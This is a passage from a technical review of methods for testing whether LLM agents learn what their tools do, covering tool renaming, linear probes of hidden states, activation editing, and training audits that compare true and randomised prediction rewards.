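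Copying may also inflate the counts of old-name calls in PIPE. Once an agent has written "go to", its own call and the error message both add the old name to its context. In Gumaan's tests, an error message that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely. The first old-name call in each run is therefore better evidence of a habit from training than the total number of such calls.

### Harder tasks and revealing descriptions

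A changed tool can be harder to use for reasons unrelated to what the agent learned. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on WebShop recordings, scored 36.2 on WebShop with the original tool names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.3 with meaningless names. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) rewrote tools in nine ways that preserved every function, such as merging two tools or splitting one, and tested eleven models on up to 32 versions. Success ranged from complete failure to 97% depending on the version. Running a sample of the tasks on a version was the only reliable way to estimate its difficulty.

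Subtracting the base model's drop corrects for this only if the base model scores high enough to drop by a similar amount. Qwen3-8B scored 10.8 on WebShop before training, so no change could have lowered its score by 20 points. Where the base model scores near zero, the evaluator should also test an untrained model that does reasonably well at the task, as GPT-3.5 did on WebShop.

The size of a change also affects how to interpret a drop in performance. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) tests two modified versions of ALFWorld's 13 tools. The first only renames the tools and their arguments. The second also merges tools, so the agent has to choose the operation through an argument. If performance drops only with the merged tools, the cause may be the difficulty of learning a new call format rather than reliance on the original names.

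Descriptions cause the opposite problem, since they can hand the agent the answer. In Lv and colleagues' multiplier test, the description contained the new multiplier, so a model with no experience of the tool could have passed. Passing shows that training did not stop the agent from reading, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the agent learned anything about the tool from execution. Varying the name and the description separately shows where the agent gets its information:

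| | Description kept | Description removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | The ordinary task | Tests what the agent remembers or can guess from the name |
| **Meaningless name** | Tests whether the agent can work from the description | Tests whether the agent can find out by trying the tool |

The description of `move_file` mentions that the tool overwrites files. If the trained agent still checks the archive before moving a file when the description is removed, and the base model does not, the agent probably learned about the overwriting in training. If both check only when the description is present, they are relying on it. Error messages can also reveal answers, and recovering from an error is an easier test when the message names the replacement tool than when it reports only a failure.

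### Agents trained on changed tools

Developers can also train an agent on changed tools, but a steady score when tools change is then harder to interpret. Lv and colleagues' remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, replaces 30% of the training recordings with altered ones. Some contain an unexpected reply followed by a corrected call, some contain a fatal error followed by a refusal to answer, and some use reworded tool names and descriptions.

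After 800 training steps, the ordinary fine-tuned agent had lost 50.4% of its accuracy on a ruled-out ticket-price tool, and the remedy cut the loss to 4.1%. When a message redirected the agent to another tool, the remedy cut the loss from 45.3% to 5.3%. It also raised the refusal rate after a fatal error from 0.2% to 99.6%, compared with 12.2% for the base model. The agent still answered most solvable questions correctly, so it was not refusing everything. The benefit for reversed lookups is less certain, because Lv and colleagues report a loss of 28.0% without the remedy in their summary, but their detailed results imply 52%.

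Much of this improvement comes from practice on the kinds of problems in the test, since the altered recordings also include redirections and fatal errors. When Lv and colleagues used only one type of altered recording at a time, each type mainly fixed the matching weakness. Recordings of fatal errors alone raised refusals to 99.2% but left large losses on everything else, while recordings of unexpected replies alone left refusals at 1.7%.

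The recordings with reworded tools contained no ruled-out tools or reversed lookups, yet training on them alone reduced the loss on the ticket-price tool to 14.9% and on reversed lookups to 10.6%. This is some evidence that rewording taught the agent the general skill of reading descriptions more carefully. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* found no such transfer. In that paper, training restored performance on a rewritten version only when that version was in the training data.

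An evaluator should therefore find out which changes an agent met during training and test it on types of change it has not seen, instead of new examples of familiar types. For an agent trained on renamed tools, a test with merged tools or a changed multiplier is more informative than another set of synonyms. The evaluator can also rename a tool in one task, then keep a tool's name but change its behaviour in the next. An agent can pass the first task by ignoring names or the second by distrusting familiar ones, but to pass both it must read what each tool does now.

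## Looking for knowledge of effects in the model's internal activity

An agent that keeps writing an old tool name, or that overwrites a file it could have saved, may still have the right information internally. An evaluator who has the model's weights can look for that information by probing. The evaluator records the model's internal activity just before a tool call runs, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the call's effect from that activity.

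### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the text before it. The hidden state at the last token of a tool call therefore reflects the history and the complete call but not the tool's reply.

The evaluator takes calls from the recorded answer key and gives each a label $y$. For example, $y$ could be 1 for calls that fail, for calls that change the state, or for calls that destroy a file. With $z$ for the hidden state at the call's last token, the probe is a logistic regression:

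$$p(y=1\mid z)=\sigma(w^\top z+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training the probe sets its weights $w$ and constant $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. To read a value, such as the number of files in a folder after the call, the probe uses one set of weights per possible value and picks the value with the highest score. The evaluator fits a separate probe at each of several layers, chooses the layer that scores best on a small validation set, and tests on tools and starting states absent from the probe's training data.

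The probe is linear because hidden states carry much of the text the model has read, and a more powerful classifier could infer the effect from that text even if the model had not. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

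*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 18 open models on 750 single-turn tasks from BFCL. The probes were trained to predict whether the benchmark's checker rejected the call. In most models that made few errors, the probes scored above 0.80 at most layers and did best in the middle and late layers. Many probes trained on some types of error still scored above 0.75 on other types. An earlier Amazon study, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), detected wrong tool choices and bad arguments with up to 86.4% accuracy.

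Both studies detect calls that don't fit the request. A model's internal activity can reflect that it passed the wrong city to a weather function without encoding what the function returns. A test for knowledge of effects needs labels that come from running the tool.

### Whether a tool is needed

The same caution applies to a result from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They gave six models tasks ranging from easy multiplication to trillion-scale arithmetic, and labeled a tool as necessary for a task if the model failed without tools. They then trained a probe on 900 tasks to predict this label from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 other tasks from the same environments, the probe scored between 0.89 and 0.96.

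The models often did not act on this signal. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the opening sentence of each reply, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

This probe detects whether the model can manage without help, not what a tool will return or change. An agent may correctly represent that it needs a payment tool without representing that the tool sometimes charges twice. A second kind of probe, in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), detects whether the model is about to call a tool, which also concerns the model's choice rather than the tool's effects.

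### The state of a program during a run

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) come closer to studying tool effects in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. They recorded 22,714 runs in which two open models repaired real software. After each edit, they ran the code and labelled four properties: whether it parsed, whether it passed all the tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether a test that had passed at the start now failed. The last is a kind of side effect that agents tend to miss.

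The probes were trained on some tasks and tested on others. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they scored up to 0.83 on whether all the tests passed and up to 0.84 on whether failures were reduced. For the other model, Laguna-XS.2, they scored up to 0.75 on whether tests were newly broken. Probes for whether the code parsed stayed below 0.60 on one benchmark, where more than 92% of the labels were positive.

These scores don't show that the models predicted the effects of their edits. Silva and colleagues gave every token between one edit and the next the label of the earlier edit. The agent may have run the tests before the next edit, so the probe could be detecting test results in the history. This is less of a problem for their probes for future edits. For Laguna, the probe for passing all tests still scored about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other when predicting 25 steps ahead.

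A probe can also score above chance on future edits by recognising which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two repair tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could give every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, it would rank 81 correctly and one wrongly, and it would tie on the 18 pairs from the same task, which count half. Its AUROC would be 0.90, although it cannot distinguish between runs of the same task.

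Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reused coding-agent runs, including those of Silva and colleagues, to predict whether a run would eventually fail. With the task and model held constant, predictors of all kinds, including probes, scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, though the signal grew stronger later. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, which was about the current state of the code rather than eventual failure, but the earlier result lacks a comparison that holds the task and model constant. For tool effects, the evaluator can make that comparison with the paired starting states in the answer key, such as the empty and occupied archives for `move_file`.

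### Controls for the probe

Even with such pairs, a probe may succeed because of the words in the history. If only one history contains a folder listing with `report.pdf` in it, a classifier that only counts words can separate the two. The evaluator should therefore train a baseline classifier on the input text alone, using simple features such as word counts, the tool's name and the step number. The most useful items are those in which the state follows only from combining several earlier calls, such as when the agent created a file, renamed it and then moved it. Word counts help little on these items, so a probe that still succeeds is better evidence that the model has kept track of the state.

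A probe could use the step number as a shortcut, because some outcomes are more common late in a run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut in reasoning text by shuffling the labels among hidden states at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes had a higher AUROC than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

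**Random labels** test whether the probe is memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

For tools, the evaluator can give each combination of tool and argument a random label. If the probe gets 85% of the real labels right and 80% of the random ones, it could have scored well by memorising combinations. If it gets only 55% of the random ones right, memorisation explains much less of its score. This control is most useful when the test reuses familiar tools in new states, because memorised labels don't help with entirely new tools.

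*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the best model for such a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task quite unlike the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so two models with different selectivity may differ only in how easily a probe can tell their inputs apart.

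An **untrained network** with the same architecture shows how much a probe can read from hidden states without any training of the network itself. Layers with random weights still pass on information about the words, so this baseline can be high. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, labelled parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on a random baseline, but with much higher selectivity.

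To study agent training, the evaluator also needs the base model and must fit a new probe for each checkpoint. Training can move a piece of information to a different direction in the hidden state without adding or removing it, and a probe from the base model would then fail on the trained one. It is still useful to run the old probe on the new checkpoint, because if it fails and a new one succeeds, the information has moved. Probe scores can also fall as training continues. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) found this in a small transformer trained on goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, where probes for the current subgoal got worse after more than 100,000 training steps.

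### Few comparisons before and after agent training

Very few published studies probe the same model before and after agent training, and none of those discussed here does so for the effects of real tools. Most studies probe only the finished model, so they cannot show what training added.

Yeats and colleagues offer a partial comparison of two models built from Llama 3.1 8B. Probes scored 0.90 to 0.95 on the version with general instruction training and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes 3, which was also trained on tool calls. This gap does not show that tool training erased knowledge, because the probes had to detect different mixtures of mistakes. The general model made argument-type errors in 37% of its calls and Hermes in 5%, and such errors may be easy to detect.

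Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. The fine-tuned models reached the goal in about 99% of familiar problems. From the middle layers onwards, probes predicted whether the next action was valid with F1 scores close to 1.0. Probes for individual facts perfectly detected whether the robot arm was empty, but often failed to detect which block was on which.

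Emami and colleagues did not report a probe of Gemma before fine-tuning, so the model may already have separated valid actions from invalid ones. Their study is more informative about the gap between hidden states and outputs. Models trained on random valid moves gave every valid next action a higher probability than any invalid one in 80% to 82% of plans. Models trained on optimal plans did so in 4% to 9%, although probes read validity almost perfectly in both. Training only on the best moves does not reward a model for giving the other valid moves a high probability, so a test based on outputs would have suggested that the models trained on optimal plans did not know the rules.

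The evaluator can avoid most of these problems by running the same recorded histories through both checkpoints, as when scoring unprompted predictions. Yeats and colleagues describe a practical way to do this. They generated the calls with a fast serving program that exposed only the last layer, then ran the saved text through a slower program that recorded every fifth layer.

### Rubik's cubes and later gains from GRPO

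*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a model learned about its environment and then measured how much it gained from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to solve 2×2 and 3×3 Rubik's cubes, which have 24 and 54 coloured squares. The model receives the colours of a scrambled cube and outputs a list of moves. It is not shown the cube after any move, much like an agent whose tools return only "ok".

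The standard version learned to predict the next move in a shortest solution. A second version first trained on random moves and predicted the colour of every square after each one. With $P$ squares and $c_{t,i}$ for the true colour of square $i$ after $t$ moves, the pretraining loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{state}} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p(c_{t,i}\mid \text{scrambled cube},\, m_1,\dots,m_t)$$

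The second version then learned to predict moves, as the standard version did. A third version trained on both losses at once, using the same solutions as the standard one. Finally, each version trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a solved cube and 0 otherwise. For the 3×3 cube, the accuracies below are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Moves from half the data | Moves from all the data | Half the data, then GRPO on the rest |
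|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| States first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| States and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

GRPO added 2.2 points to the standard version and about 4 to each of the others. Probes that read the colour of each square also scored higher on the versions that had trained on states. The third version is the best evidence that predicting states helps, because it was trained on no extra move sequences.

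To test how closely probe accuracy tracked the gain from GRPO, Gupta and colleagues trained 41 models per cube size that differed only in the amount of state pretraining. On the 2×2 cube, probe accuracy was 39% with no pretraining and 75% after five passes over an eighth of the pretraining data. Its correlation with the gain from GRPO was 0.80 on the 2×2 cube but only 0.35 on the 3×3. Leaving out the seven models with the lowest probe scores raised these correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. Gupta and colleagues argue that those models are special cases because on the 2×2 cube they solved almost nothing, so GRPO had no successes to reward, and on the 3×3 they had the most room to improve. Even so, the 3×3 result depends heavily on whether those seven models are included.

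The correlation doesn't isolate the cause either, because more pretraining improved the probe scores and may also have improved the model in other ways that made GRPO more effective. More state pretraining also wasn't always better. When it shared a fixed data budget with move training, longer training runs did best with about an eighth of the data for states.

This study shows that learning the effects of actions first can make later reinforcement learning more productive, but not that reinforcement learning teaches those effects, since the probe scores come from the models before GRPO. Rubik's cubes are much simpler than most software, because every move has a fixed effect and the researchers know every state exactly.

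### Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe shows that a classifier can extract a fact from a hidden state, but the model may never use that fact. To test whether it does, the evaluator changes the information in the hidden state while the model is running and checks whether the model's next action changes accordingly.

Gupta and colleagues did this by replacing the cube in the model's hidden state with a different one. Let $v$ be the probe's weights for a square's real colour and $\tilde v$ its weights for the new colour. For one square, the edit is

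$$h' = h - \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v + \alpha\,\tilde v$$

The middle term erases the real colour by removing the part of $h$ along $v$. The last term steers the model towards the new colour, with $\alpha$ large enough for the probe to read that colour clearly. Gupta and colleagues edited all the squares at once in several layers, then restored the hidden state to its original length. They chose pairs of cubes that needed the same number of moves to solve but shared no good next move, so a good move for the new cube was unlikely to be left over from the old one. The models trained on states switched to a good move for the new cube more often than the standard models did, which suggests that their moves depended more on the encoded cube.

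A large edit to a model's internal activity can change its behaviour just by disrupting the model. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) controls for this by comparing each edit with one of the same size in a random direction. The agents were small recurrent networks that earned a reward for steering a hidden machine into an accepted state. In one task, the agent and the environment both add symbols to a sequence, and the agent earns its reward if the sequence ends in 101.

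Allchin trained seven agents with an additional loss that helped them learn the hidden state. Editing that state changed their action to the predicted one in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions. In five agents trained on reward alone for the 101 task, the edit worked in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random directions, and in two of the five it worked no better than random. Agents that differ only in their random seed can therefore differ in whether they use information that a probe can read.

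High probe accuracy also did not guarantee a high reward in this study. On a similar task, the probe's accuracy was 62 points above always guessing the most common state, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. Agents rarely earned a high reward without knowing the state. On 153 new machines, 106 agents failed the probe test, and only two of those earned at least 85% of the best possible reward. In a small trial with Qwen2.5 language models, Allchin found that the state was partly readable from the start and remained so during reinforcement learning. This is one of the few before-and-after observations, and it does not suggest that training created the knowledge.

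Erasing information without adding anything can test whether the model needs it. If the agent behaves the same afterwards, it may not use the information, or it may also encode it in another direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that erasing a single direction is not a test of necessity. After the edit, the evaluator should train a new probe. If that probe can still recover the information, the erasure was incomplete.

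Researchers can also use the model itself to decode its hidden states. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) takes the hidden state of a model that has just read a program, transfers it to a context without the code, and tests whether the model's remaining layers can still produce the program's result. This is a stricter requirement than success with a separate classifier, because the model must be able to decode the information itself.

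For `move_file`, the evaluator would train a probe for "the archive already holds a file with this name". In runs where the archive is empty, they would add the probe's direction to the model's activations just before the agent chooses its next call, then count how often the agent lists the archive or renames a file first. They would compare this count with the result of adding a random direction of the same size. In runs where the old report is in the archive, erasing the probe's direction should make these precautions less common. If the probe detects the fact reliably but neither edit changes the agent's behaviour, the agent probably isn't using the information it has encoded, and teaching it more about the tool is unlikely to help.

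### Good predictions without the right model of the world

A model can predict almost perfectly without learning the rules behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost exactly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). When they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions followed no sensible law, and the formula that best described them differed in each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model given the true masses, distances and velocities recovered Newton's law.

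Their general method, the inductive-bias test, examines how a model learns something new. The evaluator gives each state of the environment a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the model on a few labelled histories, and records its predictions for other histories. A model that organises its knowledge by state should give the same label to two histories that end in the same state. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after history $x$ and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. Over many random labellings, the two scores are

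$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the model treats equal states alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different states. Both are needed, because a model that always outputs 0 gets a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues report the scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The results below are for transformers that learned to predict the next move on a line with five positions or in the board game Othello.

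| Transformer | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained before the test | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained models' top predictions were legal moves every time on the line and about 90% of the time in Othello. Yet the transformer trained on Othello games was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. The models had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, but further tests showed that they tended to group together different boards with the same legal next moves.

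An agent could learn its tools in the same way. Its usual next call after `move_file` is the same whether or not the move has overwritten a report, so an agent that groups states by what normally comes next would put both cases in the same group. The theorem about general agents does little to rule this out, because it applies to agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, and choosing a plausible next call requires much less.

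A model may fail the test because it does not represent the state, or because it learned an easier pattern from a few fine-tuning examples. Allchin recounts earlier work in which researchers read the Othello board from a transformer's hidden states and changed its predictions by editing those states. Those results can be consistent with the low scores found by Vafa and colleagues if a model encodes the board well enough to choose moves but does not rely on it when learning a new task. The models also differed, so the comparison is not exact.

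To apply the test to an agent, the evaluator would build pairs of histories that reach the same file system through different calls, and pairs that look alike but reach different file systems. Fine-tuning changes the model, so each random labelling needs a fresh copy of the checkpoint. The base model needs the same procedure for comparison. A higher R-IB after agent training, with no fall in D-IB, would be evidence that training had led the model to group histories by the state its tools produce.

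## Working out whether effect knowledge caused a gain in task score

If an agent's task score and its predictions of tool results both improve during training, the better predictions may have raised the score, or a side effect of training, such as less looping, may have raised it. Even good tests before and after training cannot separate these explanations.

To find out whether knowledge of tool effects caused a gain in score, an evaluator can repeat the training with the information about those effects removed or falsified and everything else unchanged. This serves the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial. If the score rises just as much in the second run, the agent did not need that information to improve.

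### Rewarding a model for correct predictions

The most informative experiments of this kind concern RWML (reinforcement world model learning). This method, from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, trains an agent to predict observations and never rewards it for completing a task. The agent first attempts a set of training tasks, and the researchers split the recordings into transitions, discarding most of those that are easy to predict. For each remaining transition, the model reads the history and the action, reasons about the likely result and writes a prediction $\hat o$ of the next observation. It makes several predictions for the same transition, eight of them on ALFWorld. An embedding model $E$, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, compares each prediction with the real observation $o$:

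$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos\big(E(\hat o), E(o)\big) > 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GRPO then makes the predictions that earned a 1 more probable.

On ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 13.0% before training to 32.6% afterwards. The share of its predictions that human annotators accepted rose from 11% to 67%, and the annotators did not know which version had written each prediction. On tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 31.9% to 38.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task success reached a success rate of 87.9% on ALFWorld when it followed RWML and 81.0% without RWML.

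To test whether better formatting or exposure to the data explained the gain, the researchers ran a control with the same transitions and the same amount of training, but rewarded the model only for producing well-formed output. ALFWorld success rose to just 15.1%, and they concluded that the rest of the gain came from learning to predict.

This control is weaker than it looks because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts:

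$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward of attempt $j$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If every attempt earns the same reward, each $A_j$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 80% of the prompts in its tool-calling training gave no learning signal for this reason. A model that already writes well-formed output would earn a 1 on almost every attempt, so the format-only control may have barely trained it. The control therefore cannot show whether training updates improve the agent regardless of what they reward.

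### Four versions of the same training

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with RWML's reward and with two altered versions of it:

- With **true targets**, the reward compares the prediction with the real next observation, as in RWML.
- With **mismatched targets**, the reward compares it with a real observation from a different transition.
- With a **random reward**, a coin flip decides whether the prediction earns 1 or 0.

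The three runs shared their prompts, settings and number of training steps, and none of them rewarded task success. Each trained model and the untrained one then attempted every ALFWorld test task 64 times. In the results below, the prompt listed the actions available at each step. Another language model judged the predictions on 1,200 separate transitions.

| Training | Success on a single attempt (pass@1) | Tasks solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) | Predictions judged correct |
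|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| True targets | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched targets | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Random reward | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

The share of the gain that a control reproduces is

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Training on true targets raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points. Mismatched targets raised it by 23.1 points, about 89% as much, and the random reward raised it by 18.9 points, about 73% as much. The model trained on mismatched targets did almost as well as RWML, even though its predictions were much worse than the untrained model's.

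The gain from random rewards is the harder one to explain. A coin flip does not depend on the response $y_j$, so the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb E\big[A_j \nabla \log \pi(y_j)\big] = \mathbb E[A_j]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_j)\big] = 0$$

However, eight coin flips all match less than 1% of the time, so nearly every group still changes the model, unlike in the format-only control. This difference could explain why one uninformative reward gave 30.4% and the other 15.1%.

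After training with random rewards, the model wrote longer reasoning (150 tokens per step instead of 113), compared alternative actions more often and almost stopped looping. Che and colleagues do not establish why random updates had these effects. One possible cause is the small bonus for varied output that all their GRPO runs included.

In two further runs, Che and colleagues scored the predictions as usual and then shuffled the scores among the eight attempts in each group, which made them as uninformative as a coin flip about which attempt was better. Single-attempt success was 28.4% with shuffled scores from true targets and 31.7% with shuffled scores from mismatched ones, close to the coin flip's 30.4%, which makes the random-reward result more credible. But these models solved only 71.5% and 75.5% of tasks within 64 attempts, against 87.2% for the coin flip. The coin flip's lead over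 true targets on this measure may therefore depend on details of the reward, or on chance.

All three uninformative rewards also raised prediction accuracy by four to seven points, so even an improvement in an agent's predictions can be partly a side effect of training.

### Without a list of actions, and in other environments

True targets gave the worst results of the three when the prompt showed only the general format of commands and the agent had to write each command itself.

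| Training | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts | Steps without a valid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 1.1% | 98.4% |
| True targets | 9.0% | 52.9% | 65.3% |
| Mismatched targets | 14.5% | 70.8% | 49.6% |
| Random reward | 14.3% | 74.1% | 55.7% |

The untrained model almost never wrote a command that the environment could carry out, so most of the gain here came from learning to do that. The model learned this better from mismatched targets than from true ones. The gain from mismatched targets was 162% of the gain from true targets, so the correct information brought no visible benefit on these tasks.

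The effect also appeared when Che and colleagues trained the model by distillation instead of GRPO. In their version of distillation, the model learns to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself that can see the next observation. With the list of actions, single-attempt success was 29.3% when the copy saw the true observation and 26.7% when it saw a mismatched one.

The gap in prediction accuracy was widest in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. True targets raised accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, and mismatched targets lowered it to 10.1%, but single-attempt success stayed between 0.7% and 1.7% in all four conditions. An agent that fails more than 98% of the time probably has problems that better predictions can't fix, so these scores are little evidence about the value of prediction.

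On VisualWebArena, where the agent works on websites from screenshots, Che and colleagues compared only an untrained model and one trained with random rewards. Training with random rewards increased the number of tasks solved within 64 attempts from 70 to 80 out of 201, a gain of 10 (interval 1 to 19). They describe this as a 14.3% improvement relative to the starting score, which is 5.0 percentage points. Because they did not train a model on true targets, the experiment shows that random rewards can help in a visual setting, but not whether true information would have helped more.

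### How far the audit can be trusted

Che and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and their intervals come only from resampling tasks. The 2.75-point advantage of true over mismatched targets could easily change sign with a different random seed. The gains of about 19 to 26 points over the untrained model are much less likely to be chance.

The agent was also small and weak, so almost any change that stopped it from looping could have helped. A stronger agent makes fewer such mistakes, so random rewards may help it much less.

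The prediction scores depend on how strictly predictions are judged. The audit's judge was told to ignore details that nobody could have inferred, such as which objects lie in an unopened drawer, and it found that true targets raised accuracy by 11 points. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* used annotators who accepted a prediction only if it had all the information critical to the task, and reported a rise of 56 points for the same base model. The training data also differed, so the model in the audit may have learned less. Most of the audit's 30-point gap between true and mismatched targets came from mismatched targets making predictions worse than the untrained model's. The audit is therefore better evidence that false expectations did little harm to task scores than that accurate ones don't improve them.

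Wrong predictions may do little harm in ALFWorld because the agent can recover from them. In one run, the model trained on mismatched targets had to heat an apple. It reasoned, wrongly, that the microwave would not work, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave anyway "just in case". The microwave heated the apple, and the agent finished the task in 14 steps. A wrong prediction uses up at most a few of the 30 steps allowed. By contrast, an agent that wrongly expects `move_file` to leave existing files alone can permanently lose a report by overwriting it.

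### Whether other results contradict it

Several results in earlier sections support training on predictions, including ECHO's gains on terminal tasks and the larger gains from GRPO in Rubik's cube models first trained on cube states. These results conflict with the audit less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in training method, scoring and type of environment.

The type of training may explain why shuffled observations did real harm in Zhang and colleagues' ActObs experiments, while mismatched targets barely hurt in the audit. ActObs trained the model to reproduce every word of a false reply, in the same recordings from which it learned its actions. RWML gives only a reward of 0 or 1 and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* directly compares RWML with supervised training on true observations.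 The supervised training changed many more of the model's weights and left it succeeding on only 2.8% of ALFWorld tasks, below the untrained model's 13.0%. When a method changes the model less, false targets can do less damage, and perhaps true ones can help less.

**Scoring.** An agent that solves a task on 5% of its attempts gets almost no credit under pass@1, but has a 96% chance of solving it within 64 attempts. Pass@64 therefore rises when an agent becomes more varied, even if it is no more dependable. In the audit's version with listed actions, true targets gave the best pass@1 of the three GRPO runs, but their lead over mismatched targets disappeared by eight attempts. The 8B ActObs model, by contrast, had an advantage only over several attempts. A claim about whether prediction training helps therefore needs to specify the number of attempts.

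The value of knowing what actions do may depend on how much of the result the environment shows. ALFWorld reports the result of each action immediately, so an agent can often try an action and see what happens. The cube models never saw the cube after a move and had to track its state themselves, which makes knowledge of effects much more valuable. Terminals are in between, since they show some effects and hide others. This ordering is plausible, but the studies used different models and controls, so it remains a guess.

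The audit also does not address one RWML result, the gain from training on predictions before training on task success. Testing whether prediction caused that gain would require training one model with random rewards and another with mismatched targets, then giving both the same task-reward training.

### Predictions that separate good actions from bad ones

An agent can predict most observations correctly and still choose badly if its few errors fall on the steps that decide the outcome. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from household tasks. Opening a cabinet may produce a long list of objects irrelevant to the goal, while heating a mug produces a brief confirmation and meets a condition for success. Training that rewards matching the text mostly teaches the agent to predict the list.

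They measure a predicted change by what it does to the agent's chance of success. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the current agent eventually succeeds from state $s$, and $s'$ the state after an action. The advantage of action $a$ is

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb E\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big] - V(s)$$

When the agent compares two actions from the same state, the term $V(s)$ cancels, so only the chances of success after each action matter. A wrong prediction changes the agent's choice only if it reverses the order of those chances.

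Gao and colleagues tested the idea on a Qwen3-4B agent partway through reinforcement learning on ALFWorld. At each step, the agent proposed four actions and took the one whose next state had the highest estimated $V$. The estimates came from a second model, the critic, which had learned to estimate $V$ during the same training.

| How the agent chose among its four proposals | Success rate |
|---|---|
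| Most common proposal | 56.9% |
| Critic's value of the result predicted by an untrained model | 61.7% |
| Critic's value of the result predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's value of the real result | 70.4% |

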